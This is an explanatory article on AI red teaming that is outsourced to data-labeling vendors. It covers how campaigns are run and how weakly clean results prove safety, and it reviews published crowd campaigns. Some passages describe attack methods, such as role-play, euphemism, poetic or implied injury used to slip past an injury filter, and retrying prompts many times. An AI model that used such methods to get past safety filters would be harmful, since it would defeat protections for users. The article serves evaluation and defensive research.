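# Red teaming outsourced to data-labeling companies, and how far its results can be trusted

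## How data-labeling companies came to test AI models

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. With an AI chatbot, the attack is usually a message. A tester tries, for example, to get the model to explain how to build a bomb or to encourage self-harm in a user who mentions it, and records what works. AI developers do some of this with their own employees. They also pay data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Appen, whose main business is supplying people to label, rate and write data for AI. Developers use the testers' conversations to train the model, and also point to them as a sign that someone tested it before release. How much such testing proves depends on who did it, on whose instructions and for what purpose.

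### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organization that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. According to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, the American military was using the term "red team" formally by the 1960s. The idea then spread to computer security, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency had teams play the attacker against classified systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up its own red teams, and a school to train them, to guard against groupthink.

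The term "red teaming" therefore covers both questioning a plan while it can still change and breaking into a system that already exists. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies have mostly kept the second practice and dropped the first. Evidence on timing is consistent with this. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), based on interviews with 17 practitioners in China, found that red teaming often took place after the product was finished and just before public release. By then, a tester can report that a model gives teenagers bad answers, but is in no position to ask whether it should be a product for teenagers at all.

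Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 and at first staffed it with cybersecurity experts, the traditional choice. Chatbots then changed what counted as an attack. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) observes that the term still covers the security of the model but increasingly means provoking it into hateful, pornographic, biased or simply wrong replies. People can do this with language and some persistence, without writing code. A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration rescinded, described red teaming as organized testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Red teaming*, advises using evaluations to measure whether a system behaves as intended, and red teaming to probe how it behaves under hostile or unexpected inputs.

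### Why labeling companies supplied the attackers

By 2022 developers were training chatbots on human preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A worker sees two replies and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot until the second model gives its replies high scores. The method requires many people to judge replies, and data-labeling companies already had such workers.

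Workers who judged model replies could start attacking the model with little change to their work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired workers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork for two tasks. In one, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The core dataset held about 44,000 comparisons from the helpful task and 42,000 from the hostile one. The tasks used nearly the same screen with different instructions, and the researchers often invited workers who found the hostile task upsetting to switch back to the helpful one. Anthropic's dedicated red-team study of the same year also used hired crowds.

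Vendors soon sold this as a service. Surge AI names Anthropic as a client for human feedback, and its *Case Studies* list "complicated adversarial testing" for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. When Scale AI opened its first testing product to customers in 2023, it announced that OpenAI was already using the product for red teaming. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on a similar launch by Sama, another labeling company, whose service included "compliance testing", which simulates situations where the model might assist copyright infringement or illegal impersonation. Sama's announcement, which CIO Influence carried, offered a workforce of more than 4,000 annotators to scale up the tests. A labeling company's advantage is that it can assign a large number of people to test a model at short notice.

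Cost also pushed developers toward outside vendors. Gillespie and colleagues note that red teams are expensive, that smaller developers may be unable to maintain one, and that such work tends to move from employees to vendors, often overseas. They compare it with content moderation on social media, which companies first gave to their own engineers and later to contingent workers. Both kinds of work deal with nearly the same forbidden categories (hate speech, sexual content, self-harm, child abuse). Relying on employees also has a similar weakness in both. Employees at the platforms underestimated harms to women and minorities.

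So companies have a decent reason besides price to look for outside testers. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) argues on Microsoft's behalf that many of the most dangerous failures take specialist knowledge, other languages or regional understanding to find, and that no single internal team has all of these. But he was arguing for invited specialists, and a large labeling workforce may have the languages without the specialist knowledge.

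### One job, from brief to system card

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs a red-teaming campaign with outsiders. It is mainly about domain experts but includes firms that sell red teaming among the possible testers. The paper and the vendors' sales pages together outline a commercial job, though contracts will divide the work in different ways.

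The developer first decides what the model must not do and writes a brief. At OpenAI, internal teams generally make the first choice of what to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model can probably do. Ideally, each area comes with a question about what the risk is, who would suffer it, and who or what would cause it. The developer also chooses which version of the model to test. Testers can use an early version without safeguards to learn what the raw model can do, or a nearly finished one to learn whether the safeguards hold. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only a model already in public use fully represents the protections that users will meet. The vendor sees only the brief and whatever information about the model the developer chooses to include.

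Next, the vendor finds people to do the testing. LXT's *LLM Red Teaming & Safety Evaluation* describes scoping the job with the client, assigning evaluators by subject and language, running a pilot and then scaling up. One employee of a Chinese outsourcing firm told Ren and colleagues that his company looks for "high-quality users", trains them as attackers and places them among its professional testers. The vendor decides who is good enough, and the developer has to trust that judgment unless the contract lets it inspect the screening.

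Screening can also select for the wrong skill. When Anthropic hired its own crowd workers, Bai and colleagues reviewed the roughly 20 who had produced about 80% of the data and kept people on for the sophistication and variety of their writing, without first checking whether their judgments were sound. They later compared about 320 choices between two replies, and the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. Choosing at random would have produced 50% agreement.

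The workers then talk to the model, and what they can find depends partly on the interface. An ordinary chat window encourages them to explore, while a data-labeling screen steers them toward set tasks and yields tidier data. OpenAI typically asks testers to record the prompt, the reply, the category of harm, and a level of risk with the reasons for choosing it. Some projects keep cruder records. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which relays an investigation by the magazine WIRED, describes a project that the outsourcing firm Covalen managed for Meta, in which hundreds of contractors logged chatbots' replies in spreadsheets. A single round in 2025 ran to more than 45,000 prompts. The project tested competitors' products, so it was not a standard pre-release test, but it gives an idea of the volume a vendor can produce. Workers see their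 instructions and the replies they get, but often don't know who the client is.

Reviewers score the results, usually under the developer's rules. Appen offers to rate how severe a harmful reply is, which kind of policy it violates and how urgently it needs fixing. Some campaigns have no separate reviewer. Gillespie and colleagues note that the crowdworkers in Anthropic's red-team study both attacked the model and judged whether they had succeeded.

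The vendor delivers the transcripts with a summary, commonly an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reviewers scored as violations. If 10,000 attempts produced 300 violations, the rate is 3%. Ahmad and colleagues explain that after a campaign, OpenAI works out which examples its existing policies cover and whether each one breaks them. Where no policy applies, it may write a new one or change its mind about what the model should do. If a developer decides that 100 of those 300 replies were acceptable, the rate falls to 2% without any new testing. That decision may be sensible, since vendors' reviewers make mistakes and policies have gaps, but it makes the final rate depend on the developer's judgment as well as the model's behavior.

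Finally, the developer retrains the model and may turn the testers' prompts into automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used red teamers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write more like them, and had a GPT-4 classifier check whether the system refused or safely rewrote the forbidden requests. The developer also writes the system card. Ahmad and colleagues write that a developer might choose to disclose there which versions were tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and some selected examples. Readers of the card see only what the developer selects, and the vendor's full delivery stays with the developer.

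### Training data and evidence from the same transcripts

Vendors openly sell the same red-team data both for improving models and for testing or auditing them. Scale AI's *Test and Evaluation Vision* (2023) proposes that a model's bad behavior be "cataloged, added to an adversarial test set for future tracking, and patched" through further tuning. Appen's *Adversarial Red Teaming Data* is more explicit, promising that red-team data, combined with Appen's audit support, provides "the safety signal for alignment and the audit evidence for compliance". DATACLAP, a much smaller vendor, advertises the same labels for fine-tuning, compliance audits and safety benchmarks in *Red-teaming and safety annotation (violence, hate, misinformation)*. Labelbox focuses more on training and offers datasets from "vetted red teamers" to improve a model's performance. Covalen described its spreadsheets for Meta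 as "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance", while Meta said that it does not train its models on competitor benchmarking. These descriptions are marketing or internal puffery, so they show what a client can order but not whether an auditor or regulator would accept it.

Fixing a model and showing how safe it is call for different data. A developer that wants to fix a model needs many violations, concentrated where the model is weak, so a worker who finds a trick that works should try fifty variations of it. A developer that wants to show how safe a model is also needs a record of every failed attempt, the range of harms and situations that people tried, how skilled they were, and which version they tested. Suppose workers spent 6,000 of 10,000 transcripts on one trick that happened to succeed in the first week. The full set would be excellent material for fixing that weakness,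 but close to useless for estimating how often the model misbehaves, because the rate would mostly reflect how long people kept using the trick.

Training on a transcript also makes it less useful as evidence. NVIDIA points out that a developer can patch a model against the known prompts in a public security benchmark, or train on them, so a perfect score no longer shows that the model is secure, though a low score still shows that it is weak. The same is true of a vendor's private prompts once the developer has trained on them. If a retrained model refuses all 300 requests it once granted, it has learned to refuse those requests and perhaps many others, but retesting it on the same 300 doesn't show how many others.

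Data that is good for finding faults can also be poorly suited to training. Anthropic's red teamers picked the worse reply at every turn, so their conversations grew steadily more harmful. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behavior thoroughly, but concluded that it was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior" and advised others training harmless chatbots to have workers mostly pick the better reply.

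The date of a test also matters, because testers attack a particular version of a model and the developer then uses the results to change it. The original success rate now describes a model that nobody will use. A claim about the released model needs a fresh test, preferably with prompts that weren't used in training. On one sales page, Scale AI offers both proprietary evaluation sets that avoid "overfitting" (here, a model's doing well on a test because it has in effect seen the answers) and custom sets that enable "precise improvements via new training data". A client can buy both, but the test loses its value if the same prompts are used for training, so somebody has to divide the prompts in advance and keep track of which are which.

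### Vendor crowds and other testers

In a system card, "external red teaming" could refer to several quite different groups of people. A vendor's crowd works to a client's brief. In-house red teamers know far more about the model and have secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that they may be unable to refuse a request, or to raise a concern in public without breaching a confidentiality agreement. The two groups may also understand the job differently. Both of the outsourced testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed described it as a security task, and one spoke of simulating hackers to find problems in networks and systems. Staff at technology companies talked more about judging the system's responses and how people react. Two interviews are weak evidence about outsourced testers in general, but a tester looking for security bugs could plausibly overlook a reply that is merely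 bad advice.

Invited experts bring knowledge that a general crowd lacks. OpenAI consulted more than 50 of them before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar announced in July 2026, has two parts. One gives money to 18 university laboratories on six continents for independent research, and it neither requires deliverables nor commissions tests of Microsoft models. Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington's share was $25,000, for Emily Tseng's research. The other part is a network of specialists who join red teaming where Microsoft's own team lacks the expertise. A claim about a product might include findings from these specialists rather than from the laboratories.

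An open contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 drew more than 2,000 volunteers, some of them children with no programming knowledge, who tried to make leading models misbehave. Scale AI provided the platform, so a data vendor can be involved even when it supplies none of the attackers.

An independent assessor, by contrast, is an outside body that judges a model, or a developer's claims about it, and is free to reach and publish an unwelcome answer. Industry terms blur this distinction. Scale AI counts itself among the "third party" organizations in AI testing, and it is a separate company from the developers, but it also sells them training data, fine-tuning and red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment among the purposes of external red teaming, arguing that outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. Outsiders can help with that, but in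 the kind of job described above the developer writes the rules, picks the version of the model, settles which replies count as violations and decides what to publish. A vendor can depart from those decisions only if its contract allows it.

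## What a red-team result can and cannot prove

A vendor that takes every instruction from its client can still prove that a model is faulty. If a tester gets a chatbot to write instructions for a nerve agent, and a chemist confirms that they would work, that proves the fault regardless of how experienced the tester was or who paid for the work. The tester's experience and the source of the money matter when testers find nothing, because a reader then has to judge how good the search was.

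Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming often serves as a kind of "existence proof". It supplies examples of bad behavior, some of them unexpected. Each example proves that one version of the model can behave badly under one set of settings, but not how often it does. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, a prompt that worked once may produce a refusal the next time.

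A red-team result also depends on people agreeing that the model's reply breaks the rules. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* separates "dissentive" risks such as hate speech, which people define and rate differently, from "consentive" risks such as leaking private data, which people agree are unacceptable. A leaked password is clearly a fault, but the vendor and the client may disagree about whether an offensive joke is one.

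A red-team exercise that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds some, because testers look for the problems their instructions describe. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed in simulations that the wording of instructions changes the results, and they conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". Even a large campaign about hate speech and weapons provides no evidence about the safety of a model's medical advice.

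### How much a clean result rules out

A model's violation rate can be above zero even when testers find no violations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a way to estimate how high the risk of a complication could be after a run of operations without one. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. They took this "rule of three" from the statistician James Hanley, whose 1983 paper was titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Applied to red teaming, if reviewers found no violations in 3,000 conversations, for example, the upper limit for the violation rate would be 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

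The rule comes from a calculation. If the model commits a violation in a share p of conversations, one conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is close to 3/n. A model with a higher violation rate could still produce a clean run, but less than 5% of the time.

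If a chatbot has a million similar conversations a day, a risk of one in 1,000 allows up to 1,000 violations daily, though the same risk may be tolerable in surgery. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models process billions every day. A behavior that never appeared in testing can therefore turn up soon after release, even if the public asks the same sort of questions as the testers. To bring the upper limit on the risk down to one in a million, testers would need three million conversations without a violation.

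Jones and colleagues used a small test to forecast a model's risk on a much larger set of prompts. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would comply rather than only recording whether it did. This probability is often small but above zero even for prompts that seem to fail. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test to the riskiest prompt in the larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts can help a developer decide where to look next, but a factor of ten in either direction is a weak basis for a safety claim. The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source.

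An upper limit is also not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use whatever they already know about the likely rate, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". If several similar models all committed violations in 0.5% of conversations, a new model with the same rate would get through 300 conversations without a violation about 22% of the time. So 300 clean conversations are only weak evidence that a new model is any better than the others.

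Upper limits are also a poor way to rank models. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare options can produce incoherent assessments. If one model passes 300 conversations and another passes 3,000, their limits are 1% and 0.1%. The second limit is lower because that model was tested ten times as much, which doesn't show that it is ten times as safe.

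### Fifty workers are not 3,000 testers

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, but in paid testing they rarely are. A worker who likes role-play will try it repeatedly. If it fails once, it will probably fail again, so the fortieth attempt adds little to what the first ten established.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with a number called the design effect:

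design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of conversations per worker, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations by the same worker. The correlation is 0 if sharing a worker makes no difference, and 1 if all of a worker's conversations turn out alike. The effective sample is the number of conversations divided by the design effect. It is how many independent conversations would give as much information as the actual ones.

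Suppose that 50 workers each held 60 of the 3,000 conversations and that the correlation was 0.2. The design effect is then 1 + 59 × 0.2 = 12.8, which reduces the effective sample to about 234 and raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 1.3%. The table shows how much these results depend on the correlation. All its figures are illustrative.

| Correlation (r) | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper limit on violation rate |
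|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 3.95 | about 760 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | about 234 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | about 6% |

A vendor cannot estimate the correlation from a clean campaign, because every conversation had the same outcome. It has to use a correlation from a campaign that did find violations, or report the limit for a range of assumed correlations.

Uneven workloads raise the limit further, and in published campaigns a few people often did most of the work. Suppose that 20 of the 50 workers held 120 conversations each and the other 30 held 20 each. The total is still 3,000, but the formula must now use the average workload weighted by conversations, which is 100 instead of 60. The design effect becomes 20.8 and the limit about 2.1%. If all 50 workers also took their ideas from one list of suggested tricks, even this correction is too small, because different workers'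 conversations are then correlated too.

### Real attackers are not a random sample

Both limits, 0.1% and 1.3%, apply only to further conversations in which the same sort of worker, with the same brief, talks to the same version of the model. Pollsters can generalize from 1,000 people to a country because they try to sample the whole country. No vendor samples the people who will attack a model after its release, and nobody has a list of them.

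Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only relative to a threat model, a description of the attack that the test is meant to represent. Their version specifies what counts as success, how often attackers pursue each harmful goal, and the conditions attackers work under, including their resources and information. A brief settles these things only for the vendor's workers.

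Attackers can also keep trying. If a prompt works 1% of the time, someone who sends it 392 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. They can change their approach after each refusal, whereas the misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues cover only attackers who don't adapt. Attackers can also publish what works. Once a successful prompt is on a popular forum, thousands of people can copy it, and its low success rate among the vendor's workers is no longer relevant.

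Attackers can also bypass the model and target the software around it. According to Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, attackers look for the weakest part of a whole system, while AI red teams often examine only the model. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares the problem to testing security at a bank. A team with lockpicks can test the doors, but the lockpicks may get in the way if the team tries to talk its way past the staff. If the team's methods don't match what the bank most needs to protect, the test can give the bank a false sense of security. Workers who have only a chat window face a similar problem when the product can also read email and run code.

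Most ordinary users aren't trying to break the model, so weaknesses that paid testers exploit easily may cause little trouble in everyday use. A model may also resist the testers' attacks but still give bad advice when someone words an innocent question badly. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends running field tests alongside red teaming to learn whether the weaknesses testers find appear in regular use and whether repeated ordinary queries reveal new ones.

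### When every tester misses

The limits above assume that testers are interchangeable, but finding some faults takes knowledge or skill that most people lack, such as a knowledge of chemistry, fluency in Yoruba, or the ability to get a chatbot to misbehave over the course of thirty messages.

Suppose that 1 potential tester in 100 could find a particular fault, and that a vendor hires 50 at random. The chance that none of the 50 could find it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, and in that case the campaign would not find the fault however many hours they worked. Hiring 300 people would cut that chance to about 5%, which is the rule of three again, applied to people instead of conversations.

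Better recruitment is far cheaper. If screening raised the share of capable testers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the chance that all 50 missed the fault would fall to about 0.5%. But the screening has to select for the skill needed to find the fault, and a vendor that doesn't know what the fault is can only guess which skill that is. It is therefore sensible to recruit several quite different kinds of people.

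Even capable testers need time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six real exercises, in which crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while red teaming in two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Under time pressure, the crowds tended to stay with the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested.

A fault that only 1 person in 100 can find may not be much of a danger in a product with a few hundred users. But if the product has a million users, 10,000 could find it at the same rate, and a single post by one of them could be enough to spread it.

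### Errors in scoring

Human reviewers and LLM judges (language models that score responses in a person's place) both make mistakes. Two rates describe their accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real violations they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable replies they flag.

Consider an invented campaign of 10,000 conversations with a true violation rate of 1%, scored by reviewers with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. They flag 80 of the 100 violations. They also flag 495 of the 9,900 acceptable replies. The total is 575 flags, so the vendor reports an attack success rate of 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate, and about six flags in seven are wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

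measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

When violations are rare, most of the reported ones are false alarms, and the measured rate comes out too high. Missed violations matter more when violations are common, and the measured rate can then come out too low. The same reviewers would report 42.5% for a model whose true rate was 50%. Poor scoring therefore makes good and bad models look more alike than they are. It also hides progress. If the developer fixed every fault in the model with a true rate of 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 5.75% to 5%.

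In principle a vendor can reverse the formula to recover the true rate, but when violations are rare, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 4% instead of 5%, a measured 5.75% would correspond to a true rate of about 2.3% instead of 1%. Rechecking each flag usually works better. An expert who reread all 575 flagged conversations could discard the 495 false alarms and leave 80 confirmed violations, each of which proves that a fault exists. To learn about the 20 violations that the reviewers missed, the expert would also have to reread a sample of the unflagged conversations.

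Missed violations weaken a clean result too. If reviewers catch 80% of violations, the upper limit on the violation rate for 3,000 independent clean conversations rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, a minor change compared with the effect of clustering. The problem is much more serious if reviewers can't recognize a whole class of harm. Someone without medical training may approve a fluent, polite answer that recommends a fatal dose. Such reviewers would catch almost none of these faults, so no number of clean conversations could rule them out.

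These calculations also assume that a correct score exists. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies seldom define success precisely, so they urge caution even about published figures for a judge's accuracy. When published campaigns have measured how far people agree on the scores, agreement has often been poor.

### Estimating how many faults remain

A vendor can check how thorough a search was by having two teams search separately and looking at how much their findings overlap. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

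Suppose one team finds 40 distinct faults, another finds 30, and 12 faults appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all faults, its 30 should be about 30% of the total, which makes the total about 100. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The formula for the estimated total is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the two teams' counts and m is the overlap. The Chapman estimate, a common adjustment for small samples, is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives about 97.

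Software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists only three required counts, which are the defects found only by the first inspector (28 in the example), only by the second (18), and by both (12). A vendor could supply these counts at little cost as long as it kept the teams apart and their lists separate.

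The estimate depends on the teams working independently. If they had the same instructions, with the same suggested attacks, and the overlap was 24 instead of 12, the estimated total would drop to 50. The teams would have found 46 faults between them, so only about four would seem to remain, but only because both teams had looked in the same places. Faults that are easy to find also increase the overlap, which hides how many hard ones are left. If the client assigns one team to hate speech and the other to fraud, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

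More teams and better models can improve the estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) sets a minimum of four inspectors for suitable results, so an estimate from two teams would be a rough guide at best. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to crowds who test software, treating successive batches of bug reports as separate catches. It describes models that allow for some bugs being harder to find and some workers being better at finding them. In its worked example, six batches contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared only once, and the model predicted 24 in total.

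Counting faults in a chatbot is harder than counting software bugs or fish. If one worker gets bomb instructions through a poem and another gets them through a play, a reviewer must decide whether they found one fault or two. Counting two reduces the overlap between the workers' findings and raises the estimate of total faults. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to computer-checked mathematics, notes that software inspections also rely on human judgment to identify defects, and that misidentification is a known source of error in ecology. It adds that the pioneering study of inspections, by Eick and colleagues, covered 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects.

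The estimate also leaves out faults that neither team could have found. If both teams spoke only English, the 42 unseen faults include only those that English speakers might find with more effort. Capture-recapture is still worth doing, mainly because a small overlap between two teams with the same brief strongly suggests that the search is unfinished. A large overlap is reassuring only if the teams were really different.

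### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing a vendor's reported attack success rate with the rate for last year's model or a competitor's. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. A new drug's two-year survival rate, for example, should not be compared with an old drug's three-year rate. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure what it is supposed to represent.

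AI researchers have made comparisons similar to the one between the two drugs. One study reported that its attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2, against 31% for a rival attack. But it sampled 392 replies to each request for its own attack and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the rival attack got one reply. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 requests, the success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% under most settings, while the rate for the best of many tries rose as they made the model's replies more random. In another test, they sent plain requests, with no trickery, up to 50 times each and succeeded on 83% of them. The best of 17 sophisticated attacks in an earlier study had succeeded on 88% with the same model, although a different judge scored the replies.

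The same ambiguity can arise in a vendor's summary. Workers might try 100 forbidden requests 20 times each and get 40 violations, spread over 25 of the requests. The attack success rate is then 2% if the vendor counts attempts and 25% if it counts requests. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which one the vendor chose can't compare it with other results.

The requests may also be poor tests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. The study that introduced the prompts had reported success rates above 80% in this category and presented them as a failure to enforce the rules. A vendor that has to fill a quota of violations in every category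 could easily produce the same kind of result.

Scoring errors can create a difference where none exists, even when the same judge scores both models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical models with identical true rates of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which researchers' judges often mistook a safe behavior of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that error with other models.

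To compare a model fairly before and after retraining, testers need fresh prompts that pursue the same goals, the same instructions and the same number of tries. Reviewers should use the same definition of success, and somebody should check their error rates on both versions. Human testers, unlike automated tests, get better with practice, so people who have already attacked the old version are more skilled when they attack the new one. Using new workers for both rounds, or assigning workers to the two versions at random, would deal with that.

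### The critics and a reply

Critics of red teaming have focused on how little of this planning takes place. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found no shared standards for what an exercise should cover, who should carry it out or what they should report. Developers published examples of harmful behavior in only half of the six cases it examined. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the problems had been fixed. The paper concludes that offering red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater".

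Sinha and colleagues compare AI red teaming unfavorably with the older practice of red teaming in cybersecurity, drawing on a review of 99 AI papers and 69 cybersecurity papers. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the red team and its host agree on aims and rules before the work starts. Cybersecurity teams normally write down the scope, the attacker they intend to imitate and the terms for disclosing what they find. Some researchers object that AI differs too much from ordinary software and that borrowed rules would stifle a young field. This is a reasonable worry about techniques, but writing down the scope of a test seems unlikely to have that effect.

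Majumdar and colleagues also object that red teaming is only a small part of the tools that AI safety and security require. Practitioners concede some of this. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current red-teaming efforts work and says many questions about how to conduct them remain open.

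Red teaming is useful for finding faults even when it measures nothing. In every case that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* studied, red teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A developer that repairs 58 faults has a better model even if another 42 remain, and it doesn't need a random sample or a confidence interval to justify the repairs. Too much emphasis on measurement could do harm. The same paper cites a warning from older security research that people share less about weaknesses when they regard red teaming as an audit.

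This is a good defense of paying for red teaming, and it applies to vendors' crowdworkers as much as to experts. But it doesn't help a developer who wants to cite the campaign as evidence that violations are rare.

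## Crowd campaigns whose results were published

Three projects from 2021 to 2023 published detailed records of paid people attacking AI models. The models are obsolete, so their failure rates can't be used to judge current systems. But the records describe the methods and give figures for how much of the work a few people did, how often reviewers agreed that an attack had succeeded, and what the crowd overlooked.

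### Three campaigns and their methods

The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, attacked the company's models. Anthropic instructed them to "make the AI behave badly", listed a few sample topics, and let them decide what counted as harmful. Workers wrote a short plan for each attack and then chatted with the model, usually for one to four turns. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two replies, which doubled their chances of getting a harmful one. At the end they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. The campaign produced 38,961 attacks. Payments to workers came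 to at least $60,000, and engineering costs brought the total to at least ten times that.

The workers faced models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each size came in four types:

- a plain language model;
- a model prompted with 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well;
- a "rejection sampling" model, which drafted 16 replies and showed only the two that an automatic scorer rated least harmful;
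- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which one they had. But the largest prompted model received 17,739 attacks, nearly half the total, because Anthropic needed those conversations to train the automatic scorer.

Redwood Research ran a narrower project whose results were easier to measure. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for machine-written fiction. The filter read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to block the fourth if it introduced an injury. Contractors recruited through Upwork, Surge AI and a Facebook advertisement tried to get passages past the filter in which somebody clearly got hurt. Surge AI reports that the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding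 of AI, and patience. Their first tricks, such as euphemisms and double negatives, failed. They did better with poetic descriptions of bleeding and with implied injuries. In one example, a character must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and then the timer runs out.

Meta's exercise was the broadest and is the least fully documented. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the language model of that name, describes a series of tests by more than 350 employees, contract workers and people from outside vendors. The testers included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They received definitions of the risk categories and a few examples, then joined subteams that each focused on one category or style of attack. The paper doesn't separate the vendors' findings from the employees'.

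### A few people did most of the work

About 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or about 620 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. In Redwood's project, more than 100 people labeled text, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Readers who go by the headcount in a system card can therefore think a campaign was far more varied than it was.

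Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how good each worker was at drawing out harmful replies and found that some were much better than others. When they adjusted their comparison of the models for these differences, their main conclusions held. Random assignment and a statistical adjustment can keep a few prolific workers from skewing such a comparison, but they can't show how a model would respond to attacks that nobody tried.

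The crowd also wasn't representative of the public. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey about themselves, 94 were white, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether workers' backgrounds affected what they found.

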